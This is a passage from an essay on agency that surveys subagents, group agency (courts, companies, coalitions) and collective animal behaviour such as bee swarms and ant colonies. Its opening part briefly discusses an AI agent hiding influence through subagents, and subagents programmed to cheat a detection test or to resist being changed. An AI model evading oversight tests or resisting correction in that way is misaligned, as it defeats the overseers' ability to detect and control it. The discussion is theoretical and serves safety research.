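- The subagent's existence would be evidence that a powerful agent had existed earlier. Learning about both would therefore be worth less than the sum of learning about each separately.
- When an agent creates a subagent, importance may suddenly move from one place to another. A drop in importance could also mean that the agent has failed.
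- If the creator still controls the subagent, changing the creator's goals remains very valuable. If it doesn't, changing them achieves much less.

Armstrong also considers an agent that tries to hide by basing its behaviour on the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, so that every atom matters. He answers that the atoms would stop mattering if the agent were gone.

The proposal measures influence rather than agency. Knowing about an asteroid heading for Earth would be extremely valuable, while knowing about Wanderer would have little value. Armstrong accepts that his definition may pick out important things that aren't agents. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, also from 2015, he concludes that the method detects influential decisions, of which creating a subagent is only one kind.

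That later essay also explains why it is hard to define a subagent directly. A subagent might be a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be either a work of art or a slow computer. Armstrong's best suggestion is that subagents react and plan. For example, a meteor that would otherwise have had a huge effect on the future has very little, because something diverts it. This resembles the test of persistence, which checks whether a disturbed system gets back on course. But he objects that a creator who knew the definition could program its subagents not to react in that way. Unlike a thermostat, a system that understands such a test might cheat on it.

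### Managed and unmanaged subagents

More recent discussions of agent foundations distinguish subagents by how much control the larger agent keeps over them. A managed subagent works within limits that another agent sets. It can't consider certain options, its manager can change it without its consent, and it loses influence if it works against the manager's goals. An unmanaged subagent can pursue its goals by any means it thinks of and can resist attempts to change it. The difference is a matter of degree, although cases seem to cluster towards the two ends.

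Suppose someone wants caffeine and part of her mind takes on the task of making coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so she decides to have tea. A managed coffee-making subagent would then stop, but an unmanaged one would keep pushing her to walk to a café or try to interfere with her making tea. A larger agent therefore has a reason to limit the subagents it creates, at least if their goals are narrower than its own.

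The limits may also make a subagent less capable. Advocates of the distinction argue that blocking a few unwanted ideas tends to block many useful ones too, just as a good employee does less useful work under a manager who checks every decision. They recommend choosing subagents that want to cooperate and then trusting them. The evidence for this is mostly personal observation, and it's hard to trust a subagent whose goals nobody can inspect.

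Managing a subagent is different from suppressing it. Compressor stops Wanderer from acting but doesn't change Wanderer's goal, whereas a manager can also restrict what a subagent considers or give it a new goal. A managed subagent can still be an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, which allows even an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. But the coffee-maker becomes a subroutine if the manager decides when it starts, what it does at each step, and when it stops.

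## When do several agents form one larger agent?

Franklin and Graesser describe scheduling programs, each acting for one user, that form a group to arrange a meeting. The programs share this goal and pursue it intelligently as a group. Once they settle on a time, they disperse and may never form the same group again. Because the group doesn't persist, Franklin and Graesser call it a society of agents rather than an agent.

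They do count Sumpy as an agent, although its four components hardly communicate, while scheduling programs must communicate to arrange a meeting. So they can't be using the amount of communication to decide whether several agents form a larger one.

The short life of a group of scheduling programs isn't a very convincing reason by itself to deny that the group is an agent. While the programs are running, the group reads its users' calendars and writes to them, which affects what it reads next. An adult mayfly may live for only a day, and nobody thinks this stops it from being an agent. Franklin and Graesser could answer that the mayfly goes on acting until it dies, while the group has only one task. They also consider treating all the scheduling programs at a workplace as one permanent agent, but they think this would stretch the ideas of sensing, acting and having an agenda. They think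 the choice depends on which description is more useful.

Another reason for doubt is that the group seems to have no view of its own. Each program keeps a record of what its user wants, but there may be no record of what the group wants. Philosophers who defend group agency look for groups that do have views of their own.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. The usual example is a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. She owes them only if she had a valid contract and did something it forbade.

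| | p: valid contract? | q: forbidden act? | p and q: damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, a court that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. It would hold that there was a contract and that she did what it forbade, but deny that both are true.

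The court can avoid this by voting on p and q and accepting whatever follows. The defendant then has to pay, even though two of the three judges think she shouldn't. Alternatively, the court can vote only on damages. She then doesn't pay, but the court can't explain why by saying that p or q is false, since a majority accepts each of them.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments on p, q and "p and q" if it has to work for any consistent views the members might have, count the members equally, and settle every proposition by the same rule. Voting on the premises avoids the problem because it uses different rules for different propositions, settling p and q by a vote and "p and q" by logic.

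For List and Pettit, an agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them, and a group can be an agent in this sense if it is organised in the right way. A court's beliefs, for example, still depend on what its judges believe, but they depend on the judges' answers to all the connected questions, so knowing how many judges believe "p and q" doesn't tell us whether the court believes it.

The same problem can arise over a longer period. If a committee accepts p in January and q in March, but a majority rejects "p and q" in June, the committee has to overrule that majority or contradict its earlier decisions. To stay consistent, it has to keep track of what it has already decided, which gives it a kind of persistence that the scheduling programs lack.

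The court's view also depends on the judges voting sincerely. Judge B thinks the defendant owes nothing. If the court votes on the premises, B can get that result by dishonestly voting "no" on p, which leaves p with only one vote out of three. A group may therefore find it hard to keep views of its own when its members care about what those views lead to.

### The same kind of thing at every level

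A court has views and so do its judges, so one theory might describe both. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies and states. He has no settled answer to what makes a collection of agents a "superagent". In practice he uses Dennett's criterion, which is whether modelling the collective as an agent is useful. By this standard a company often qualifies and a crowd in a shopping centre usually doesn't. Kulveit is interested in systems that can usefully be modelled as agents on at least two levels at once.

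He wants the theory to meet three demands:

- It should use the same type of object at every level. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory has agents at the bottom and something else at the top, so we can't apply it again to a group of groups.
- These objects should represent beliefs and goals. Different levels should be able to believe different things, and one level should be able to have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.
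- It should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the superagent gains agency at the expense of its subagents.

List and Pettit's approach does fairly well on the first two demands, since a court and a judge can both have a set of judgments. It can also express one kind of conflict, in which the court holds the defendant liable and most of the judges disagree. But it doesn't describe a court that tries to change its judges' minds. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames come close to what he wants but represent actions better than beliefs or goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as beliefs that an agent makes true by acting.

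Kulveit compares the present situation with the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew something about conflict and few people expected mathematics to connect what they knew. He would like a theory that could even define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, while others have desires that "trust the whole". He also hopes the theory would help with AI systems whose training has produced parts that track different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

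A theory could meet all of these requirements and still not settle when several agents form one larger agent. For example, a formalism might be able to describe a company and its employees as agents without giving a way to determine whether a particular company is an agent.

### Two players and a coin

In a review of Kulveit's post, Vanessa Kosoy offers a toy model that does give verdicts, and calls it extremely simplistic. Suppose an agent makes the decision d*. We can ascribe a belief ζ and a utility function u to it if d* is the only decision d that maximises

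E[u(o)], where w ~ ζ(d) and o ~ G(d, w)

Here w is the state of the world, o is the outcome, and G gives the probability of each outcome for every decision and state. ζ(d) is what the agent believes about the world if it decides on d, so its beliefs can depend on its decision. If no combination of beliefs and utility function makes d* the single best choice, we can't ascribe intent to the agent.

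Suppose two players each choose heads (H), tails (T) or "coin", which means tossing a fair coin to decide. The outcome is the resulting pair of sides. Both players choose "coin". For the first player, the second is part of the world. We can suppose that the first player wants the two sides to differ and believes the second will somehow make the same choice as she does.

| First player's choice | What she expects from the second | Chance that the sides differ |
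|---|---|---|
| H | H | 0 |
| T | T | 0 |
| coin | coin | 1/2 |

Given this belief and goal, "coin" is her only best choice. We can explain the second player's choice similarly, by supposing that he wants the sides to match and expects her to do the opposite of anything definite he chooses. Both players can therefore have intent.

The pair is different because nothing is left outside it to have beliefs about. Any intent has to come from how much it values the four possible outcomes. Two coins make these outcomes equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is

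¼ [u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)]

If both players flip coins, the pair's expected value is an average of the values of the four outcomes, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. If HH is worth the most, for example, the pair would do at least as well by choosing H twice. If all four outcomes are worth the same, every choice is equally good. Flipping two coins is therefore never the only best choice, so we can't ascribe intent to the pair. If both players had chosen H, we could have ascribed intent to the pair by supposing that it valued only HH.

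The model proves that agents with intent can form a group that has none. But whether a group has intent depends on what else is in the world. If we add a third player, and the pair believes he will guess any definite combination it picks, then tossing two coins becomes the pair's best way to avoid being guessed. The model also attributes collective intent too readily to pairs that choose definitely. Two strangers who happen to pick H and T for unrelated reasons count as having collective intent, because we can say that the pair values only HT.

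### Dividing the cake

In Kosoy's model, a pair of agents either has a utility function or doesn't, and the model doesn't describe how two agents with different goals would come to share one. Coalitional agency is a proposed approach to this problem. It comes from people working towards a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

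A standard answer in decision theory is that agents who merge should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob have ten cakes, that each values every extra cake equally, and that Alice gets a of them. If her weight is w, the merged agent maximises

wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

When w is more than 1/2, this total is highest if Alice gets all ten cakes, and when w is less than 1/2, it is highest if Bob does. When w is 1/2, the total is always 5, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to Alice. Its goals no longer include fairness between Alice and Bob, so it has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to giving all the cakes to one of them.

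One reply is that they have no reason to want a fair split. If each cares only about the expected number of cakes, both might agree to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, since this produces more cakes in total. But each would then have a reason to lie about the cost, and whoever got nothing would have a reason to break the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract had the same weakness.

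Supporters of coalitional agency therefore suggest that agents merge by agreeing on a way of making decisions in which each agent does best by acting honestly. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. For a more complicated agent, they suggest that subagents bet against each other on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value. The prices of the bets would serve as the larger agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote as its goals.

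If this worked, it would meet Kulveit's first two demands and partly meet the third, since the subagents would keep competing. But it is still a conjecture that bargaining would lead agents to this arrangement. Critics also object that agents who trusted each other could do better by becoming a single maximiser, because separate decision-makers sometimes act at cross purposes. Supporters accept this inefficiency, as democracies do, because they think handing over all the power would be riskier.

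### Doing better than the parts would alone

A committee can have a flawless procedure and still achieve only what its members would have achieved without the committee. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) proposes measuring how much agency a whole adds to that of its parts, without trying to say where agency begins.

Watson starts with a ball that rolls down a slope into the first dip and stays there, even if a deeper valley lies beyond the next rise. To reach the valley, it would first have to go uphill in the right direction. Watson compares this climb to giving up one marshmallow now to get two later, and he treats such delayed gratification as a sign of goal-directed behaviour.

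A ball with momentum has a very limited ability to take detours, since it may roll over a bump and end up lower. Its momentum carries a little information about the slope behind it, which helps if the slope ahead is similar. But it loses this information whenever it changes direction. A system with a detailed internal record of the landscape could take long detours through places that look worse and end up somewhere much better.

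For a group, we need to know what counts as "lower". Watson assumes some goals for the parts and asks whether their organisation helps them meet those goals. Suppose two departments of a company together lose two hours of work a day by using an old file format. If both switched to a new one, they would lose no time, but if only one switched, they would lose three hours a day converting files. Departments that thought only about tomorrow would keep the old format, because the first switch makes things worse. If the company gets one department to switch and then the other, the daily loss rises from two hours to three and then falls to zero. In Watson's terms, a company that does this has more agency than the departments have without it.

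He applies this to cells, assuming that each one tends to survive and reproduce. A body helps its cells do this, because loose cells don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that live on dry land for decades. This gives the organism more agency than its cells without assuming that the organism has its own goal of surviving.

A manager could have imposed the change of format, in which case the foresight belonged to the manager. Watson also asks whether parts can become organised without a designer. He describes a network whose parts settle into a compromise until a disturbance shakes them out of it, and then settle into another. Better compromises tend to be reachable from more starting points, so they come up more often. If the parts gradually change their connections in response to where they settle, the network can learn to find better compromises, even though no part has information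 about the overall result.

Watson thinks that behaviour that arises this way belongs to the whole. He illustrates this with two small neural networks that have learned to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Both get all four training examples right, but their internal units do different jobs, and the networks give opposite answers for half of the range of possible inputs. The training therefore didn't determine what any one unit would do. Someone who knew all the original connections and every training step could still work out the result, and Watson accepts that such a mechanistic account may exist. But he claims that we can't divide that account into a separate history for each part.

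The main difficulty is that this measure ties a group's agency to how well its parts do. A company might beat its rivals by working its employees to exhaustion. It might plan years ahead and get what it wants, but if the employees' goals are health and free time, its organisation serves them badly, and it gets no credit on Watson's measure. Kulveit wants a theory to describe just this kind of case, in which a superagent gains at its subagents' expense. The result also depends on which goals we assume for the parts, as Watson acknowledges. If we assume the employees want only money, the company may score well.

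### The reach of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin measures an agent by how far the largest goal it can pursue extends in space and time. A bacterium might seek sugar a few micrometres away over the next few minutes, while a person can work for something that will happen on the other side of the world after her death. On this view, several agents form a larger one when together they pursue goals larger than any of them could pursue alone.

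In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin gives the example of someone who locks the fridge in the evening and hides the keys. The person she will be at midnight would trade her long-term health for a snack, but is too lazy to look for the keys. Levin counts the midnight self as one of the parts the larger self has to deal with. The larger self changes the midnight self's options and lets it follow its own inclinations, without controlling its every movement. Levin thinks that bodies direct their cells in a similar way.

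The idea that a larger agent has larger goals than its parts fits bodies and fridges better than human groups. A cathedral may take two centuries to build, longer than any mason lives, but each mason can aim for it to be finished one day. The goal's size therefore doesn't show that it belongs to the group. A group's goals can also be smaller than its members'. A village chess club may want only to win the local league while its treasurer is trying to prevent a war, and the club doesn't seem any less united for it.

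Keeping tight control over its parts may also make the larger agent less adaptable. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent* (2024) describes systems as stacks of layers and presents a theorem, the "Law of the Stack", that the adaptability of the lower layers limits that of the higher ones. The paper compares software with fixed lower layers to an inflexible bureaucracy, which can adapt only from the top down. For example, if a company's clerks must always follow a script, the directors can rewrite the script, but the company can't respond to anything the directors haven't noticed. This supports the earlier point that limiting what managed subagents can do may also make them less useful.

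Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, are more sceptical about finding agents at every level. They imagine moving something to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. If it would keep maintaining itself and reproducing for a while, it is a candidate for having goals. If it would survive only when returned to a particular position, any goals belong to the larger thing it is part of.

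Most organisms pass this test, and so do many insect colonies. A liver fails because a surgeon would have to reconnect it to the blood supply. A human gene fails too, since the cell wouldn't copy it unless it was in the right place on a chromosome. Pieces of DNA called retrotransposons can spread copies of themselves to new places in the genome. Many encode the proteins they need for this and pass the test. Many others don't, and pass only in a cell where other retrotransposons supply those proteins. So the result depends partly on the environment, and Bourrat and Barron admit they have no general way to choose one.

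They apply the test only to living things, but it seems to give sensible results for human groups if we drop the requirement to reproduce. A company that moved to another city with all its staff would probably carry on, while its payroll department, alone in a new building, would have nobody to pay. The test rightly excludes the department, because it can't keep going by itself. But it might also exclude an employee who couldn't cope without her company, even though she is certainly an agent.

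### People, phones and companies

Enactivists also require agents to maintain themselves. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups, and people together with machines, can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, though these might seem to apply only to single organisms.

Her argument relies on Fred Cummins's point about the kitten whose mother is warming it. The kitten isn't an agent in this case because the activity comes from its mother. But if we treat the mother and kitten as one system, the activity comes from inside it, and Cummins saw no reason why that system shouldn't be an agent.

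Tomczyk applies this to a person using a smartphone to solve a problem. She follows Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a person and a tool form one thinking system if each continuously affects the other, which would exclude a person and her hat. According to Tomczyk, the person and the phone together draw a boundary around themselves, start their own activity and pursue something they value. She grants that the person makes all this true, but thinks it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative comes from.

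This makes agents very easy to create. If the initiative can come from any part, whenever a person uses a tool closely enough there are two agents with the same goal, the person and the person with the tool. Barandiaran and colleagues introduced the individuality condition so that an observer wouldn't have to decide where an agent ends. Tomczyk replies that observers can pick out different systems for different purposes, but that each must still meet the conditions. But if the person alone explains why the larger system meets the conditions, it isn't clear what we gain by calling that system an agent.

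Groups are a harder case because an enactive agent has to produce itself. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't make its members the way a cell makes its own components. People can also leave a group or belong to several at once, so they don't give it a clear boundary. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by saying that a social system consists of communications. For example, in a company an invoice leads to a query, which leads to a correction, and the company continues as long as each message produces others. Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explains how the messages arise from what people do.

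Tomczyk accepts that this leaves problems about production and boundaries unsolved. She still concludes that some groups are agents, but only because living people enable them to be. She could have made more of what happens when a company fails. A company that stops earning money can't pay its staff, so they leave, and the activities that made up the company stop. This is much more like a bacterium running out of sugar than a thermostat in a cold room. Companies can therefore reasonably be said to have something at stake, unlike groups such as the scheduling programs, which lose nothing when they disperse.

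### Is group agency just a way of talking about members?

When a company sues a rival, a director decides to sue, lawyers prepare the case and a clerk files the papers. The company seems to have done nothing beyond what these people did. On this view, "the company sued" is a convenient summary, like "the average family has 1.8 children", which doesn't imply that there is such a family.

One reply is that the same argument would show that people aren't agents either. Everything a person does is also something her cells do, and as Levin points out, anyone who examines a decision closely enough will see only physics. The philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, whose work Tomczyk discusses, similarly argues that explaining a group's powers through its members and their relationships doesn't remove those powers. If it did, almost nothing would have powers, because we can explain what nearly any object does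 through its parts.

This answers the claim that a thing with parts can't act, but it doesn't show that any particular group does. Elder-Vass's example is a queue, which makes people wait their turn through a norm that no individual in it could impose. A traffic jam also makes drivers wait, and it isn't an agent. Tomczyk concedes that it is hard to ascribe a goal to a queue, so the example is better evidence that groups have effects of their own than that they have aims.

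"The court thinks that she owes damages" would be false as a summary of what the judges think, since two of the three disagree. A sceptic can correctly say that it summarises their votes on p and q together with the rule for combining them. But this summary has to include the rule as well as the votes, and List and Pettit never claimed that the court's view came from anything else.

Bourrat and Barron accept that we can in principle explain everything a living system does without mentioning goals, but think mentioning them can still be useful because the full explanation may be too long to use. They allow this even for things that fail their test, so someone can say that the heart is for pumping blood. The danger is that people start to take the shorthand literally. They complain that Levin's writing is sometimes unclear about whether cells and tissues really have goals or only behave as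 if they did. They also recall biologists who once explained animals' behaviour as being for the good of the species and so overlooked how selection acts on individuals.

It is easy to make the same mistake about companies. Someone who assumes that a company wants to make a profit may not notice that a manager is running a division to increase her own bonus. In that case, we can predict more by describing the members than by describing the group. In other cases, describing the group works better. A company may go on paying pensions that it promised forty years ago, after everyone who made the promise has left. Someone who knows nothing about its employees can still predict next month's payment from the fact that the company keeps its commitments.

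A human group's agency is also less secure than a body's. As Tomczyk notes, people can know what their group is doing and change their behaviour because of it, which cells can't. Judge B can work out where the court's procedure is leading and vote to stop it. But the same ability lets a committee notice and correct contradictions between its decisions, which the scheduling programs have no reason to do.

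## Can a swarm be an agent?

A swarm is a group whose many members respond only to what is near them, without a central controller, and still produce ordered behaviour as a group. Flocks of starlings, schools of fish and colonies of ants are all swarms. Thousands of starlings can turn together, even though they have no procedure that they know about and can change, as the judges of a court do. Most definitions of an agent count each bird or ant as one, but they don't make it obvious whether the group has goals as well.

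### Order from local rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate flocks without plotting a path for every bird. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in order of priority:

1. Avoid colliding with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

Each rule gives an acceleration in some direction, and the boid applies these in order until their magnitudes add up to its maximum. If the maximum is 1 and the rules give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, the boid applies the first two in full and only 0.1 of the third, the rule for staying close.

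The boids respond only to their neighbours. In an earlier version, they steered towards the centre of the whole flock, which made a scattered flock converge on that point all at once. With the local rule, a boid deep inside the flock barely changes course because it has neighbours on every side, while one at the edge turns inwards. The flock can also split to go round a pillar, because boids don't react to distant flockmates going the other way. Reynolds writes that real flocks give a "strong impression of intentional, centralized control", but nothing in his program represents the flock as a whole.

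Animals can also coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings, which biologists call stigmergy. Many ants lay a trail of pheromone, a chemical signal, between food and the nest, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes how ants reinforce the trails to better sites more strongly. The colony comes to favour the better food, even if no ant has visited both places, because the trail to it is stronger.

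When a team of longhorn crazy ants drags a large piece of food over gravel, some of the ants that aren't pulling move pieces out of the way. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* reports experiments with beads in which this clearing made the journey significantly shorter. The ants tended to remove the beads most likely to block the load and drop them where the load was less likely to go. An ant starts clearing after it finds a fresh pheromone mark left by another ant recruiting help. It then has a 25% chance of going on to clear more beads without further information.

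The paper calls this behaviour goal-directed, but it is hard to say whose goal it is. Moving a bead achieves nothing unless other ants bring the load that way. But an ant that responds to a mark would presumably clear beads even if an experimenter had put the mark there and no load was coming. The connection between the clearing and the load depends on how the ants signal to one another, and no single ant needs to represent that connection.

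### Flocks, colonies and bodies

Stapleton and Froese distinguish three kinds of system according to where the agents are. They use the enactive definition of agency, which requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

| | Are the members agents? | Is the group an agent? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent system | yes, at least in the loose sense used in software | no | a flock |
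| Multi-system agent | no | yes | a human body, if its cells aren't agents |
| Multi-agent agent | yes | yes | an ant colony |

Only a multi-agent agent, an agent made up of agents, is a collective agent in their sense. A group of scheduling programs isn't one, because under the enactive definition neither the programs nor the group is an agent.

They treat Reynolds's rules as a model of flocks in general. They leave open whether a flock is an individual. It doesn't produce its own birds and has no membrane, but it forms itself, and they consider it a real pattern in Dennett's sense, not one imposed by an observer. A flock probably meets the asymmetry condition, because it moves itself and isn't just pushed by the wind.

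The flock does not meet the normativity condition. Stapleton and Froese think that a system has norms of its own only if it can be nearer to or further from breaking down, and can do something about it. A flock exists if and only if the birds follow all three rules, so it can't be nearer to or further from breaking down. It also can't adapt, because it would have to change its internal dynamics, which consist only of the three rules, and any such change would end the flock.

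Reynolds's simulations count against this step, because the boids still flocked when he changed the rules. The flock was bouncy when attraction and repulsion varied in proportion to distance, and it moved more smoothly when he used the inverse square of the distance. A boid can also ignore the rule about staying close while it avoids a wall, then return to its neighbours. Because the inward pull is stronger at the edge, a flock that starts to scatter tends to draw together again. A group can therefore be more or less of a flock, and a flock can recover from partial failure. Real flocks may also adjust to danger, since Reynolds notes that predators seem to strengthen the flocking instinct.

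The conclusion about flocks could still be right for another reason. Recovering from a disturbance isn't enough to have norms, since even the marble in its bowl does that. Barandiaran and colleagues also require that each process in an agent would run down if isolated from the others. A starling that loses its flock is in more danger from hawks, but it goes on flying and feeding. Birds that bunch together when a hawk appears are protecting themselves, and the flock's survival is a side effect.

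An insect colony fails if its food runs out, so it has something at stake that a flock doesn't. Biologists often call colonies of ants, bees and termites "superorganisms", because their members relate to the colony somewhat as cells relate to a body. Stapleton and Froese point out that the workers are too specialised to survive alone. Chemical markers identify the colony's members, guards keep others out, and workers even die defending it. The colony also produces its own new members, and workers respond to its food levels and temperature in ways that keep both within safe limits.

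Stapleton and Froese conclude that a colony can arguably meet all three conditions and may be the clearest example of a genuine collective agent. But they doubt that it is integrated tightly enough to be an individual, because only behaviour holds it together. For a colony to move, they say, every ant has to walk to the new place. They have the opposite doubt about the human body, which can make its own cells destroy themselves and so may leave them too little agency. They end by treating agency as a matter of degree, with colonies somewhere between flocks and bodies.

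The point about movement isn't a strong reason for doubt. In some ant species, including the *Temnothorax* ants discussed below, workers carry many of their nestmates to the new nest. And a person can walk only because individual muscle cells contract. The cells in a body, unlike the ants in a colony, are attached to one another, but it isn't clear why attachment should matter more than whether the parts depend on one another to stay alive.

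### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

Even if a colony qualifies as an individual, we need evidence that it pursues goals. The best-known evidence comes from honeybees. In spring a colony divides, and the old queen leaves with a swarm of perhaps 10,000 bees. The swarm settles in the open while scouts look for a new home. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Visscher and Passino, describes how the biologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of a swarm. Dancers in a hive usually advertise food, but these carried no nectar or pollen, which suggested that they were scouts reporting possible nest sites.

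A scout's waggle dance shows the direction and distance of the site she has found, and she dances more intensely for a better one. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Most bees in the swarm never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, swarms nevertheless consistently agree on the best site.

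Scouts also interrupt one another. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and colleagues, 2011) describes how a scout follows a bee dancing for a rival site, then lunges and butts her while giving a vibrating signal. In the study, the scout followed for an average of three circuits of the dance and gave an average of 2.4 signals, each lasting about a fifth of a second. The scout used her head to make contact 98% of the time. A dancer that receives several of these signals stops supporting her site and becomes uncommitted.

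The decision comes when enough scouts, called a quorum, support the same site. The scouts then prompt the rest of the swarm to warm their flight muscles to about 35 °C, and the bees take off together.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of this process. Let x_i be the share of bees committed to site i, and x_u the share that is uncommitted. Then

dx_i/dt = γ_i x_u − α_i x_i + ρ_i x_u x_i − Σ_j β_ji x_j x_i

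where j runs over the rival sites. The first term represents bees that discover site i for themselves, the second those that lose interest, the third those that other bees recruit, and the last those that give up because of stop signals.

Suppose two sites are equally good, with γ = 0.05, α = 0.2 and ρ = 1 for both. Without stop signals (β = 0), the swarm settles with about 41% of the bees supporting each site, so it never decides if the quorum is 50%. With β = 1, the swarm ends up with about 79% supporting one site and 1% supporting the other. Either site can win, depending on which happens to get ahead.

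To see why, let D be the lead of one site over the other, x₁ − x₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dD/dt = (ρx_u − α)D

Stop signals don't directly change one site's lead over the other, because both sites lose bees to them at the same rate. But the signals increase x_u, the share of uncommitted bees, and the site with more supporters recruits more of these bees. In this example, a lead grows only if more than 20% of the bees are uncommitted. Without stop signals, x_u settles at about 18%, so any lead disappears. With them, an evenly divided swarm would have about 42% of its bees uncommitted, so even the slightest lead grows.

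The comparison of sites therefore happens in the swarm, even though individual bees mostly don't compare sites themselves. The swarm also seems to have the goal of getting all its members into one good cavity. It can reach this outcome from many starting points and recover when support is split. Stop signals are particularly good evidence of this goal. When two sites are equally good, a scout gains nothing for herself by promoting one over the other, but if the swarm divided, one half would have no queen.

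A sceptic could object that each bee only follows rules about when to dance, interrupt and fly. As with companies, the same objection would apply to people, because they are made of cells. Seeley and colleagues compare the swarm to a brain, in which separate populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for different options, but the two may still differ in ways that matter.

### Ant colonies and decoys

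*Temnothorax* ants live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and rotten twigs, so they often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a scout that finds a suitable site leads a nestmate there by "tandem running", with the second ant following close behind. The recruit inspects the site and may start recruiting too. Scouts recruit faster to better sites, so those sites fill up sooner. Once enough ants are in a new nest, the scouts switch to carrying nestmates and larvae there, which is much quicker.

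Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether colonies choose more consistently than single ants. They used a well-known way to provoke inconsistent choices. Ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose one nest is darker and another has a narrower entrance, and ants find the two about equally attractive. A third nest, the decoy, is as dark as the first but has an even wider entrance, so it is clearly worse than the first. The decoy shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, but it can make the first look better by comparison. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that honeybees and hummingbirds make the same mistake when choosing between sources of nectar.

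Sasaki and Pratt found that a decoy nest changed the preferences of lone ants but not those of whole colonies. Their explanation is that a lone ant has to assess all the nests and can be misled when it compares them. In a colony, different ants assess different nests, so few make the misleading comparison.

*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model of how a colony could choose between nests without any ant comparing them. Each ant accepts a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keeps searching. Suppose ten scouts have different standards, from 1 to 10. A nest of quality 7 satisfies seven of them, and a nest of quality 5 satisfies five. If equal numbers visit each nest, the better one will tend to gain recruits faster. Adding a third nest, of quality 2, doesn't change any scout's standard.

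Decision times also suggest that colonies and lone ants choose differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, compared two models. In the first, an animal weighs its options against each other, so having two good ones should slow it down. In the second, it assesses them in parallel and takes the first to succeed, so a second good option shouldn't cause a delay. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier findings that lone ants take longer when two nests are similar, while colonies take less time. It also cites a perceptual task in which colonies did better than single ants when the difference was hard to detect, but worse when it was easy.

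Consistent preferences make it easier to treat the colony as an agent in Dennett's sense. Assuming that the colony wants a dark nest with a narrow entrance is enough to predict its choice without considering the decoy, whereas the same assumption about a lone ant may give the wrong answer. But consistency doesn't establish that the colony has a goal, since a kitchen scale also ranks two bags of flour the same way whatever third bag is on the table. A colony's consistency isn't guaranteed either, because recruitment is self-reinforcing. A recruitment rate that works well for two nests may be too high or too low for five, so changing the number of options could change the colony's preference.

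The colony's behavior before and after the choice is better evidence of a goal. It starts looking for a new nest when its current one deteriorates, keeps moving its members until most or all of them are in the new nest, and starts again if that nest deteriorates. This is a maintenance goal, like the Mars rover's. The decoy experiment also shows that the colony can pursue this goal more reliably than a single member can.

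### Eighty ants and a T-shaped load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave groups of longhorn crazy ants and groups of people the same puzzle at different scales. They had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, doesn't work.

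The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes trials with ants working alone and in groups of about 7 or about 80, and with people working alone and in groups of 6 to 9 or 26. The ants took part because the load smelled of food and their nest lay beyond the second slit. Some of the human groups wore masks and sunglasses and weren't allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as the ants do.

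The success rates below are from the study, as reported by Giancotti in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. The measures for people and ants differ, so the percentages for people can't be compared directly with the results for ants.

| Solver | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ants | very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | about half eventually solved it |
| About 80 ants | all eventually solved it |
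| Single people | about 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People in groups who couldn't talk | about 17% solved it in under 13 attempts |
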